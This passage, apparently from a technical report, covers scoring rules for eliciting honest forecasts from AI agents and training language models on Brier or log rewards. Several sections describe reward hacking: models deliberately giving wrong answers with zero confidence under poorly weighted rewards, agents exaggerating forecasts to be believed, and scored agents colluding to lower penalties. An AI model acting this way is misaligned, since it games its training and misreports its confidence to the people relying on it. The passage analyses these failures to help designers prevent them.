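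The right correction depends on how much the agents' information overlaps. If both agents had seen the same signal, they would always agree, and events they forecast at 0.8 would happen 80 percent of the time. Raising that forecast to 0.942 would make it overconfident. So the designer has to fit the correction to past forecasts from the same group and refit it when the agents change. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) estimates α, β and the weight on each source from training data.

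Scoring the uncorrected average gives the agents a reason to make the correction themselves. If one agent is honest, the other minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 0.99 after a "high" signal. If both adjust to each other, they settle on 0.94 after "high" and 0.06 after "low". Their average is then perfectly calibrated, but neither agent is, because a "high" signal is right only 80 percent of the time. Scoring the corrected average solves this problem because honest reports already give the group nearly its best possible score, but an agent can still gain from being believed.

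### A claim that correlated agents underreport

Wang (2026) argues in the preprint *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* that agents with positively correlated beliefs systematically understate the chance of an uncommon event when each minimizes its own Brier penalty. In the main simulation, five agents forecast an event with a base rate of 0.3. Wang reports that their average forecast is too low by 0.375 and that the group misses 7.25 times as many events as it would if each agent reported its belief.

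The theorem behind this claim contradicts the preprint's definition of a belief. Wang defines agent 1's belief b₁ as the probability of the event given what the agent has seen. Among all the cases with a belief of b₁, the event must therefore happen with frequency b₁, and the report that minimizes the expected Brier penalty is b₁ itself. The theorem also assumes that the probability given both agents' beliefs is their average, so that

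E[y given b₁] = ½(b₁ + E[b₂ given b₁]).

Wang concludes that this differs from b₁ when the beliefs are correlated. But the definition requires it to equal b₁, which happens only if the expected value of b₂ given b₁ is also b₁. The same must hold with the agents reversed, and together these conditions imply that the agents always have the same belief. Wang has assumed that the average of two different calibrated forecasts is calibrated, and Ranjan and Gneiting proved that this can't be true unless the forecasts are always the same.

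The claim still fails without the assumption that beliefs are calibrated. The formula would then pull high beliefs down and low beliefs up, and the average report would still equal the base rate. The downward shift in Wang's preprint comes from an algebraic error. The proof needs the average of b(1 − y) − (1 − b)y, which simplifies to b − y and averages zero, but the preprint uses b − 2by instead.

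The reported numbers don't support the theorem either:

- Beliefs that average 0.3 can't fall by 0.375 on average without going below zero. The simulation may have counted shifts that would have made some reports negative.
- Wang's own formula predicts a shift of 0.027 for these settings, and another simulation in the preprint found 0.007.
- In a further table, the shift for five agents is −0.353 when their beliefs are uncorrelated and −0.357 when the correlation is 0.5. Correlation is supposed to cause the shift, but it makes almost no difference.
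- On three real datasets, the models' predictions had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The calibration error of the Brier-based combination was 0.018 or less on all three, far too small for a bias of 0.375.

The preprint proposes rewarding agents for their marginal contribution, which is how much better the group's decision turns out with an agent's report than without it. It claims that this makes honesty a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the other agents do. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can't affect how well the group would have done without it, which is correct. But the proof also requires that an honest report always lead to the group's best decision, and this isn't true when the coordinator averages the reports.

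For example, suppose four agents report 0.7 whatever they have seen, and the fifth believes 0.5. If the fifth reports honestly, the average is 0.66 and the coordinator funds the project at an expected loss of 0.1. If the fifth reports 0.1, the average is 0.58 and the coordinator avoids the loss. The fifth agent therefore earns a marginal contribution of 0.1 by misreporting and zero by being honest.

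Wang's simulations also contradict the claim. When agents repeatedly adjusted to each other under marginal-contribution payments, with a correlation of 0.5, the group missed about nine times as many events as it would have with honest reports. When agents couldn't see the others' reports, the group missed at least 100 times as many. Wang attributes such results to slow convergence and limited information, but an agent with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know or adapt to what the others do.

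The preprint is still right that individually calibrated agents can have a miscalibrated average, although earlier research had established this. An underconfident average can also miss events. In the two-agent example, 94 percent of the projects that both agents rate 0.8 are strong, but an alarm set at 0.85 would never go off because the average never exceeds 0.8.

Weighting models by their past contributions may also help protect the group's forecast against corrupted models, whatever its effect on incentives. In one test, five of ten models always reported 0.01. The weighted combination missed 1.6 percent of network attacks, compared with 26.8 percent for the median report. But in another test with half the models corrupted, the weighted combination missed 64.6 percent of events, so this protection isn't reliable.

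### Paying each agent for what it adds

A designer who wants each agent to be honest can score every report separately, but this may reward the same information more than once. An agent that copies another's report gets the same score as the agent that did the work. Rewarding each agent for its marginal contribution gives the copier nothing, but it also gives the original agent nothing, because the group would do just as well if only one of them were removed.

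Robin Hanson's market scoring rule (2003) avoids paying for copies by having agents report in sequence. Each agent sees the current forecast and can replace it. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) gives the payment as the score of the agent's report minus the score of the report before it. An agent can't change the earlier report, so if it reports only once and gains nothing else from its report, it does best to report its belief.

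Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and both agents in the two-signal example see "high". The first agent changes the forecast to 0.8, and the second combines this with its own signal and changes it to 0.94. If the project is strong, the Brier penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.04 and then to about 0.003, so the first agent receives 0.21 and the second about 0.037. If the project is weak, the first loses 0.39 and the second about 0.25.

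The next table gives the average reward under each method, on a scale where always reporting 0.5 earns zero. The marginal-contribution row measures the Brier loss of a fully corrected average.

| Method | First agent | Second agent with its own signal | Second agent that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Market scoring | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0 |

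Market scoring also limits the total reward the designer gives out. Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so the total depends only on the starting forecast and the final one. With a Brier score and a starting forecast of 0.5, the total can't exceed 0.25 however many agents take part. The final report is the group's forecast, so the designer doesn't have to average the agents' reports or correct the result.

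Later agents can earn less for equally good signals. An agent that can report more than once may also gain by waiting. Suppose a project succeeds only if two independent conditions hold, each with probability 0.5, and each of two agents can check one condition. The forecast starts at 0.25. The first agent expects to earn 0.0625 if it immediately reports what it knows. If it instead leaves the forecast unchanged until the other agent has reported, then uses both pieces of information, it expects to earn 0.125. The designer can prevent this by allowing each agent only one report.

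Market scoring doesn't remove the gain from being believed either. If the coordinator acts on the final forecast, the last agent faces the same choice as a single agent with a Brier penalty, so the designer still has to subtract the gain.

### Collusion between separately scored agents

Agents can collude against proper scoring rules even when the designer knows every outcome. In Chun and Shachter's example, one forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.2 and another believes it is 0.8. Under the Brier score, their honest reports have a total penalty of 0.68 whether or not the event happens. If both report 0.5, the total is 0.50 in either case, so colluding always reduces their total penalty by 0.18.

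The forecasters have to share the reduction in their total penalty, because otherwise whoever's honest forecast was closer to the outcome loses by colluding. If the event happens, the forecaster who believed the probability was 0.8 gets a penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.04, while the other gets 0.25 instead of 0.64. A transfer of 0.30 from the second to the first leaves each of them 0.09 better off than with honest reports. If the event doesn't happen, the transfer goes the other way. Agents trained on the sum of their scores don't need transfers, because each already benefits from a lower total.

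Chun and Shachter prove that two or more forecasters who disagree about the probability of a yes-or-no event can coordinate their reports to guarantee a better total score under any strictly proper scoring rule. Under the Brier score, they can all report their average belief, which reduces their total penalty by an amount that grows with the square of their disagreement. For forecasters who believe 0.4 and 0.6, the reduction is only 0.02. In an example in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), experts who believe that the chance of rain is 40, 50 and 90 percent all report 60 percent, which lowers their total Brier penalty by 0.14 whether or not it rains.

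When colluding agents all report the average of their beliefs, a coordinator who uses only the simple average gets the same forecast as before, but can no longer tell which agents to trust in future. Under the log score, collusion can also change the average. Two agents who believe 0.5 and 0.1 have an average of 0.3, but they must both report 0.25 to raise their total score by the same amount whichever outcome occurs.

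Scoring agents relative to each other doesn't solve the problem. Chun and Shachter show that when each forecaster's payment is its own score minus the group's average score, any two or more who disagree can still gain by colluding, as long as at least one forecaster is outside the coalition. Later researchers looked for other payments:

- *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities* (2020) proposes a strictly proper method that rules out certain gains if the agents can't report probabilities too close to 0 or 1.
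- Neyman and Roughgarden removed that restriction in 2022, in a rule that Edwards (2024), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Mechanisms Without Expected Arbitrage*, describes. With two agents, each receives its own Brier score minus the other's, plus a constant multiplied by the probability that the other gave to what happened. The Brier scores cancel in the total, so the colluders' joint reward depends only on their average report. Raising that average increases the reward after one outcome but lowers it after the other.
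- Edwards proposes matching the agents in random pairs and paying each one its own score minus its partner's. Two colluders in the same pair can't gain, because their payments always add up to zero.

Neyman and Roughgarden's rule stops agents from guaranteeing themselves a gain by misreporting together, but they can still raise their expected rewards. Suppose two agents both believe an event has probability 0.8, and the constant is 2. If both report honestly, each has an expected reward of 1.36. If both report 1, each has an expected reward of 1.6, because each benefits from the other's overstatement.

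Edwards claims to remove gains on average as well, but the proof covers only colluders who are paired with each other. With four agents, two colluders are paired with outsiders two-thirds of the time. The outsiders' scores don't depend on what the colluders report, so colluders who believe 0.2 and 0.8 again lower their combined penalty by 0.18 if both report 0.5. Edwards's alternative arranges the agents in a random ring and subtracts the previous agent's score, and it has the same weakness when the colluders aren't next to each other. A designer should therefore also limit the agents' opportunities to coordinate, for example by collecting their reports separately.

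### Teams in a forecasting tournament

Communication between forecasters can also be useful. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift et al., 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. One question was whether the UN General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. The forecasts came from a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, which used the Brier score to score the forecasts of competing research groups. Moore's group randomly assigned its forecasters to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive either an hour of probability training or none.

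They measured overconfidence as the average probability that forecasters gave to the outcome they considered most likely, minus how often that outcome happened.

| Condition | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

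Moore and colleagues report that forecasters were overconfident by 3 percent in general and by 1 percent when they had training and worked in teams. Training mainly made people less confident, while teamwork mainly made them more accurate. Untrained teams and untrained individuals showed no statistically significant difference in overconfidence. Errors were larger than these averages when forecasters were most confident. They expressed complete certainty in 7.8 percent of forecasts, but only 84 percent of those came true.

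The experiment doesn't show that scoring a pooled forecast improves calibration, because team members shared information and reasons but each submitted their own forecasts and received their own Brier score. Someone who skipped a question got the median score of the teammates who answered it, which gave them a reason to help the team. For the first two years, a leaderboard ranked members within each team. Moore and colleagues feared that this encouraged rivalry, so they replaced it with a ranking of teams in the third year.

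The forecasters also had little to gain from being believed, because they received a fixed payment for taking part all year and making at least 25 forecasts, regardless of accuracy. The results therefore support letting agents exchange evidence and scoring each agent individually, at least when the agents have no stake in the decision.

### Calibration given what others report

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, study when agents can combine their information by exchanging forecasts alone. They use a stricter condition than ordinary calibration, called cross-calibration. One agent's forecasts are cross-calibrated with another's if they remain accurate when sorted by what the other agent reported.

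The two agents in the earlier example fail this test. When one agent reports 0.8, the project is strong 80 percent of the time, but that rises to 94 percent if the other also reports 0.8 and falls to 50 percent if the other reports 0.2. If the first agent hears the other's report and changes its own to 0.94 or 0.5 accordingly, it passes. A designer can run the same test on past forecasts to check whether agents are using each other's reports.

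In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) develop a procedure in which two parties see different information about the same cases and take turns making predictions, without sharing the information itself. Each party has to make its predictions as accurate as its own information allows, separately for every combination of its current prediction and the other party's previous one. If a further condition holds, their final predictions after enough rounds are about as accurate as those of the best rule in a chosen class of rules that use both parties' information.

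The further condition is that whenever the combined information can improve on a constant forecast, at least one party's information can do so by itself. Without this condition, the parties may agree and still learn nothing. Suppose two parties each see a separate fair coin toss, and the event happens if exactly one coin lands heads. Each forecasts 0.5 and hears the other forecast the same, so neither changes its forecast, even though the two tosses together determine whether the event happens.

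Shi and colleagues show why sharing probabilities matters more than sharing recommended actions. In one example, Alice and Bob have to decide whether an event is more likely than not. Alice starts at 0.7 or 0.3. Bob's information moves the forecast up or down by 0.15. Alice's further information moves it by another 0.10, but she needs to know Bob's information to tell which way. If they exchange probabilities, Bob changes a 0.7 to 0.85 or 0.55, so Alice can work out what he knows and make the final 0.10 adjustment.

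If they exchange only "yes" or "no", Bob says "yes" whether his probability is 0.85 or 0.55, so Alice learns nothing from him. In a quarter of cases, their final decision differs from the one they would make with all the information.

Probabilities help only if the listener can interpret them. Agents can overstate their confidence or move too far towards the previous speaker's forecast. Shi and colleagues correct for this by using a strictly proper score to train a predictor that estimates the outcome from the current report and the previous one. They tested this on a task in which two agents saw different parts of the same maze and had to agree on a move. Language models' uncorrected probabilities were often no more useful than just naming a move, but corrected probabilities consistently improved their decisions.

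These agents all wanted the same result, so the experiments don't test strategic misreporting. The correction can fully recover an agent's belief only if, given the previous report, different beliefs lead to different reports. It could therefore undo a consistent exaggeration, such as Cleo's. It couldn't recover the beliefs of agents that all report exactly 0.6 to win funding, because an agent that believes 0.4 sends the same report as one that believes 0.6.

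## Using the score as a reward in training

Training a language model on a proper scoring rule leads it to report its confidence honestly only if the rest of the reward and the training algorithm preserve the rule's incentives, and either can fail to do so.

### One training step

Many researchers train models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question. The event to forecast is now that the model's own answer is right. One step goes like this:

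1. The model writes a group of responses, each with an answer and a stated confidence m.
2. A program checks the answers and sets y to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. It calculates a reward for each response, such as y − (m − y)².
4. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. The difference is called the advantage.
5. An update makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

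| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.715 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.565 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | −0.09 | −0.365 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.64 | −0.915 |

A single training step isn't enough to identify the honest confidence, because higher confidence always scores better when the answer is right and lower confidence always scores better when it is wrong. The model learns to state 0.7 only because, over many questions that look equally hard to it, 70 percent of its answers are right, and the updates that raise and lower its stated confidence balance at 0.7.

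*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this noise. Before a model writes a confidence from 0 to 100, it assigns a probability to each possible number. ConfTuner calculates the average Brier penalty over these numbers, weighted by those probabilities, and reduces it directly, without sampling. This trains the stated confidence but does not reward the model for finding better answers.

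### Where the outcomes come from

The program can check answers to mathematics or trivia questions against a key immediately, but it can't score a forecast until the outcome is known. Researchers often take forecasting questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Each question then comes with a crowd forecast (the market price) and, eventually, an outcome.

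*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on about 2,000 live questions a day. It stores each forecast with the steps that led to it, then calculates the reward and updates the model once the event resolves. By then the model may have changed, so the update may be based on a response it would no longer give. Questions that resolve quickly also influence the model sooner than long-range ones.

Training on past questions avoids waiting for outcomes but can leak them to the model. Xu et al. distinguish leaks in the material the model receives, such as an article published after the forecast date, from leaks through its original training data. Either kind lets the model lower its Brier loss by finding or remembering what happened and reporting 0 or 1. The same confident reports score badly on questions about the future, where the model has no outcome to find or remember.

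Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, gave each Polymarket question a random forecast date and supplied news headlines from before it. Every forecast date in their test set came after the last training question resolved. They used another language model to find and exclude test questions whose headlines contained information from after the forecast date.

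The choice of questions can also leak outcomes. Suppose that in June a designer collects 100 questions, each about whether a particular event will happen by December. Twenty of the events have already happened, so the designer keeps those questions and leaves out the 80 that are still open. Every question in the set then has the answer "yes", even if only 40 of the 100 events will happen by December. Turtel and colleagues dealt with this by restricting the test set to questions whose original closing date had passed.

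They also trained on each question only once, in date order, because going over the questions again taught the model the outcomes themselves.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses market prices to approximate the true probabilities in rewards that don't use outcomes. If a reward penalizes the squared gap between the report and the price, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting the price it expects. The feedback is immediate and less noisy than a single yes-or-no outcome, but the model also learns the market's mistakes.

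### Adding a Brier term to a correctness reward

The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, called RLCR, uses the reward from the table above:

reward = y − (m − y)².

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that more confidence was warranted on some questions than on others. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't been trained on. Calibration error here means expected calibration error.

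| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The prompt also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, but this explains only a small part of the improvement in calibration. Adding the analysis to the model trained on correctness alone reduced its error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the Brier term had an error of 0.09 without the analysis.

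The case for the combined reward is weaker in mathematics. After training on 15,000 problems, accuracy was 72.7 percent with the Brier term and 72.9 percent without it, and the Brier term cut the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. A separate confidence model also reached 0.10 and was better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones, but it requires the designer to train and run a second large model.

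### When a wrong answer pays better

An agent scored only on its confidence can avoid any penalty by choosing an obviously wrong answer and reporting zero confidence in it. A reward for right answers discourages this only if it is large enough compared with the scoring penalty.

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, and the model reports p honestly. Its expected reward for correctness is p, and its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), so the total is

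p − p(1 − p) = p².

This total rises with p, so a better answer always receives a higher reward. With the log score, the total is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.1 this is −0.225, which is lower than the 0 given to an answer known to be wrong.

| Chance that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and doubled Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.575 |
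| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.073 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.311 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.225 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the log version, a model gets a higher reward by being wrong on purpose when its chance of being right is below about 65 percent. Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect below 50 percent.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards a model can exploit in this way. Let f(m) be the reward for a right answer with confidence m, and g(m) the reward for a wrong one. If the combined reward is proper, a small increase in p, the probability of a right answer, raises an honest model's expected reward at the rate f(p) − g(p). Since f rises with confidence and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. So if a right answer with zero confidence earns at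 least as much reward as a wrong one with zero confidence, the model never gains from giving a worse answer.

With a Brier term of weight k, a right answer at zero confidence gets a reward of 1 − k and a wrong one gets 0, so k can't exceed 1 or the wrong answer would get the higher reward. The log score fails at any weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 0. A designer can still use it by setting a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues show that a log weight of about 0.19 is safe if the model can't report a confidence below 1/203.

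An agent that also gains from being believed needs a heavy penalty, which conflicts with the limit on k. If an agent needs η = 4 to keep its exaggeration small, the designer has to set the reward for a right answer to at least 4. The forecasting agent in the running example can't escape the penalty by choosing an easier project to forecast.

Tan and colleagues tested whether training would find the exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on several datasets with different rewards and recorded its accuracy.

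| Reward | BigMath, hard | DeepMath, hard | Modified HotpotQA, easy | Modified HotpotQA, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and log | 27.5% | 0% | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | 31.9% | 0% | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log, weight 0.19 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 20.9% |
| Correctness and Brier | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

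Without a reward for correctness, the model gave up on every dataset. With the doubled Brier penalty, it lost about a sixth of its accuracy on the easy HotpotQA questions and more than half on the hard ones, which suggests that it gave up selectively. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

On BigMath the same reward did almost no damage, even though the model was usually wrong on the hard questions and had the same incentive to give up. Tan and colleagues leave open the question of when models exploit the reward in practice, so a good result on one dataset doesn't show that the reward is safe on another.

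Safe rewards can still slow learning. Under p², raising an answer's chance of being correct from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.1 when only correctness counts. Another of Tan and colleagues' safe rewards adds about 0.016. Training with it gave only 29 percent accuracy on the hard DeepMath questions, possibly because the incentive was so weak.

### Rewarding agreement instead of stated confidence

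A model's confidence can also be measured by how often it gives the same answer. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) sample eight answers to a question and use another program to judge which ones mean the same thing. Their calibration reward for a right answer is the share of the other seven that agree with it, and for a wrong answer it is the share that disagree. They want the model to be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong.

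Suppose one of the eight answers is right and the seven wrong ones are all different. No other answer agrees with the right one, so it scores 0, while each wrong answer scores 1. The update then makes the right answer less likely. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward alone, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19 percent to about 3 percent within 2,000 examples.

Their full method adds 1 for a right answer and multiplies the calibration reward by a weight that rises from 0.8 to 1.2 during training. At the start, the lone right answer scores 1 and the wrong ones 0.8, so the update favours the right answer. By the end, the wrong ones score 1.2, while even two matching right answers would score only 1.17 each. At least three of the eight answers then have to be right for the update to favour them over scattered wrong ones.

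This may help explain why the full method raised accuracy to 27 percent, while rewarding correctness alone raised it to 31 percent. The full method's calibration error was much lower, at 0.10 compared with 0.26. A designer who wants to protect rare right answers on hard questions could keep the weight below 1 throughout.

### How the optimizer can undo a proper score

After subtracting the group's average reward, standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions, but it can make overconfidence the best policy even when the scoring rule is strictly proper.

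Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and the model's group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.9, scored by the Brier rule.

| | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9 after dividing | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The honest forecast has the better average reward. But with two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation always turns the better reward into +1 and the worse one into −1. The forecast of 0.9 gets the better reward whenever the event happens, so the update favours it on average. The large penalty for being confidently wrong makes the score proper, but after the division it counts no more than the small gain for being confidently right.

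The problem remains in larger groups. If all the forecasts are close to m, raising one slightly improves its Brier reward in proportion to 1 − m when the event happens and worsens it in proportion to m when it doesn't. The spread of the rewards is proportional to the same quantity in each case, so dividing by the spread cancels it. The upward push when the event happens is then as strong as the downward push when it doesn't. Forecasts therefore drift towards 1 if the event is more likely than not, and towards 0 otherwise, as they would under absolute error. The same happens with the log score.

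Bereket and Leskovec (2025) showed the effect with the log score in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. In a simulation with 20 types of question, each with its own true probability, a simple model could report any probability from 0.01 to 0.99. Standard GRPO trained it to report 0.01 or 0.99 for every type. They then trained Qwen3-4B on data from real gene-editing experiments to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell.

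| Task | Calibration error, dividing | Without dividing | Accuracy, dividing | Without dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.239 | 0.002 | 75% | 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 | 0.036 | 67% | 68% |

Accuracy barely changed, so a designer who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the problem. PPO and RLOO, two other common algorithms that don't divide by the group's spread, also produced well-calibrated models. Bereket and Leskovec didn't train a model with the Brier score, but they calculated the advantages it would produce and found the same bias.

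Turtel and colleagues' results with real events and a Brier reward fit this analysis. Without other safeguards, standard GRPO put 39.3 percent of forecasts below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Removing the division reduced this to 7.9 percent, but the model then sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish. Penalizing such text made it less common but didn't eliminate it.

Subtracting the group's average is harmless. Bereket and Leskovec show that, with four responses per question, this reduces every expected advantage to three quarters of its true value but doesn't change which response does best. Designers who still want to control the size of updates could divide by a fixed number, which would treat both outcomes alike.

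### Models trained to forecast real events

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. Their best model used ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward but doesn't divide by the group's spread of rewards. They tested the model on 1,265 later questions, averaging its predictions over seven runs and counting each missing forecast as a Brier loss of 0.25.

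| Forecaster | Brier loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The market's forecasts were still much better, although they may have reflected information that wasn't in the headlines.

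Training on a scoring rule seems to matter more than which rule is used. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* tested its five versions on 965 new questions, and all had a lower Brier loss and calibration error than the original model. The version trained on the Brier score had the lowest Brier loss and was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The one trained on the log score had the best log score and the lowest calibration error.

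The reward can also train a forecaster to find information. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 2,113 Polymarket questions while letting it search the web, read pages and retrieve data series. To remove material from after the forecast date, they blocked certain sites, checked publication dates, and then had a language model judge each remaining result. The reward was 1 − (m − y)², or 0.55 if the model gave no forecast. An honest forecaster always expects a reward of at least 0.75, so it never gains by declining to answer.

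After training, the model answered nearly every question, up from 79 percent, and made fewer searches. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The two errors aren't fully comparable, because Afifi and colleagues calculated each only from the questions the model answered.

They also report that the trained model beat four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.5, by a Brier loss of 0.254 to 0.256. That difference is too small to mean much with 265 test questions. More importantly, both models did slightly worse than always reporting 0.5, which would have given a loss of 0.25. The questions were hard, because Afifi and colleagues had kept only those with a market price between 0.10 and 0.90, but the market price had a loss of 0.189. Hiding the price from a model raised its loss by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the effect of training.

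*Do Your Own Research* therefore gives better evidence that training reduces overconfidence than that it teaches a model to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Turtel and colleagues' results are more encouraging about the second effect, because their model's loss was well below 0.25.

*AlphaBet* (2026) scores a model on the same question at several dates as new information arrives. Its reward also includes penalties for invalid answers and tool calls. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, these penalties don't change which forecasts are best. Intuitively, a model can avoid the penalties whatever probability it reports, so they give it no reason to change its forecast. A bonus for sounding decisive would give it a reason to change its forecast.

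### Checking the trained model

A designer should judge the trained model by a proper score on new questions, and compare it with a constant forecast at the base rate. This comparison would have shown that a Brier loss of 0.254 was no better than the constant forecast's. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports calibration error but never uses it to choose between methods, because a constant forecast can bring it to zero. The same paper measured one model's accuracy twice on the same mathematics problems and got 74.85 and 73.90 percent, so the designer should also repeat the test before trusting a small improvement.

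The designer should check resolution separately. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A constant confidence gives 0.5. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, RLCR raised the AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.54 to 0.69. When Yu and colleagues applied RLCR to Llama, the trained model's average calibration error was 0.163, slightly below the original model's 0.173, but its AUROC was also lower, at 0.70 compared with 0.75. They suggest that RLCR was drifting towards a constant confidence. The comparison is imperfect because they measured the original model's confidence by agreement among 16 answers and the trained model's by the number it stated.

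If the model chooses its own answers, the designer should also compare its accuracy on easy and hard questions with that of a model trained only on correctness. Lower accuracy mainly on hard questions, with many answers given at zero confidence, suggests that the model has learned to give deliberately wrong answers.

The models in this section's training experiments gained nothing from being believed, so their good calibration doesn't show how they would report to a coordinator who acts on their forecasts. The designer can test this by asking the same questions in two versions, one in which the model benefits from a high report and one in which it benefits from a low report. An honest model would report the same probability in both. Comparing the two versions also cancels any shift that mentioning incentives causes equally in both. If the difference between a model's two reports has a standard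 deviation of 0.2 across questions, 400 questions give a standard error of 0.01 for the average difference.

That test shows only how the model responds to a gain described to it. If the final system will reward the model for being believed, the designer should also train a copy with that reward and check whether its reports cluster at the coordinator's cut-off.

Calibration can get worse on unfamiliar questions. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03 on HotpotQA but 0.21 on the other datasets. Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, and its error ranged from 0.04 on trivia to 0.20 on questions about common misconceptions. The designer should therefore test several kinds of question and report the results for each separately, since an average can hide poor calibration on some of them.

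A designer can check for overconfidence without knowing the right answers by sampling several responses to a question and adding up the model's average confidence in each different answer. If only one answer can be right, a total above 1 shows overconfidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the totals for RLCR were close to 1 on HotpotQA but tended to exceed 1 on unfamiliar datasets.

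## Deciding whether the penalty makes a report a costly signal

A model can score well on past questions and still give a coordinator no reason to believe its next report. The report is a costly signal only if a strong claim carries a larger penalty for agents with weak projects than for agents with strong ones, and the coordinator can learn from that difference.

### What made education a signal

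In the education example, a unit of education costs the more productive workers half as much, and a requirement of 1.5 units separates the two groups. Spence shows that any requirement between 1 and 2 units would also work. Below 1, the less productive workers would get the education too, and above 2 nobody would.

The employer expects educated workers to be more productive and pays them more, so only productive workers find the education worthwhile, which confirms the employer's belief. If the requirement rises from 1.1 to 1.9 units, the employer learns nothing new, but the productive workers' cost rises from 0.55 to 0.95.

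Signalling can even leave all the workers worse off. Suppose a third of them are less productive. An employer that ignored education would pay everyone the average, 1.67. With a requirement of 1.5 units, the less productive workers get 1, and the more productive get 2 minus 0.75, or 1.25.

Spence adds that education may be a signal for some jobs but not others, because its cost may be related to one skill and not another. The same limit applies to forecasts. A penalty for wrong forecasts of success can lend credibility only to claims about success. If the agent also writes that its project matters more than the others, that claim is still cheap talk.

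### Single crossing

Spence's result depends on single crossing, the condition that the marginal cost of a stronger message is lower for a sender whose private information supports it. Under a Brier penalty with weight η, an agent who believes q but reports m adds η(m − q)² to its expected penalty. The derivative with respect to m is 2η(m − q), which is the marginal cost of a higher report. The cross-derivative in m and q is −2η, which is negative, so the marginal cost falls as q rises and single crossing holds.

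The table shows the cost of raising a report from 0.7 to 0.8 when η = 1.

| Belief (q) | Added penalty at 0.7 | Added penalty at 0.8 | Cost of the higher report |
|---|---|---|---|
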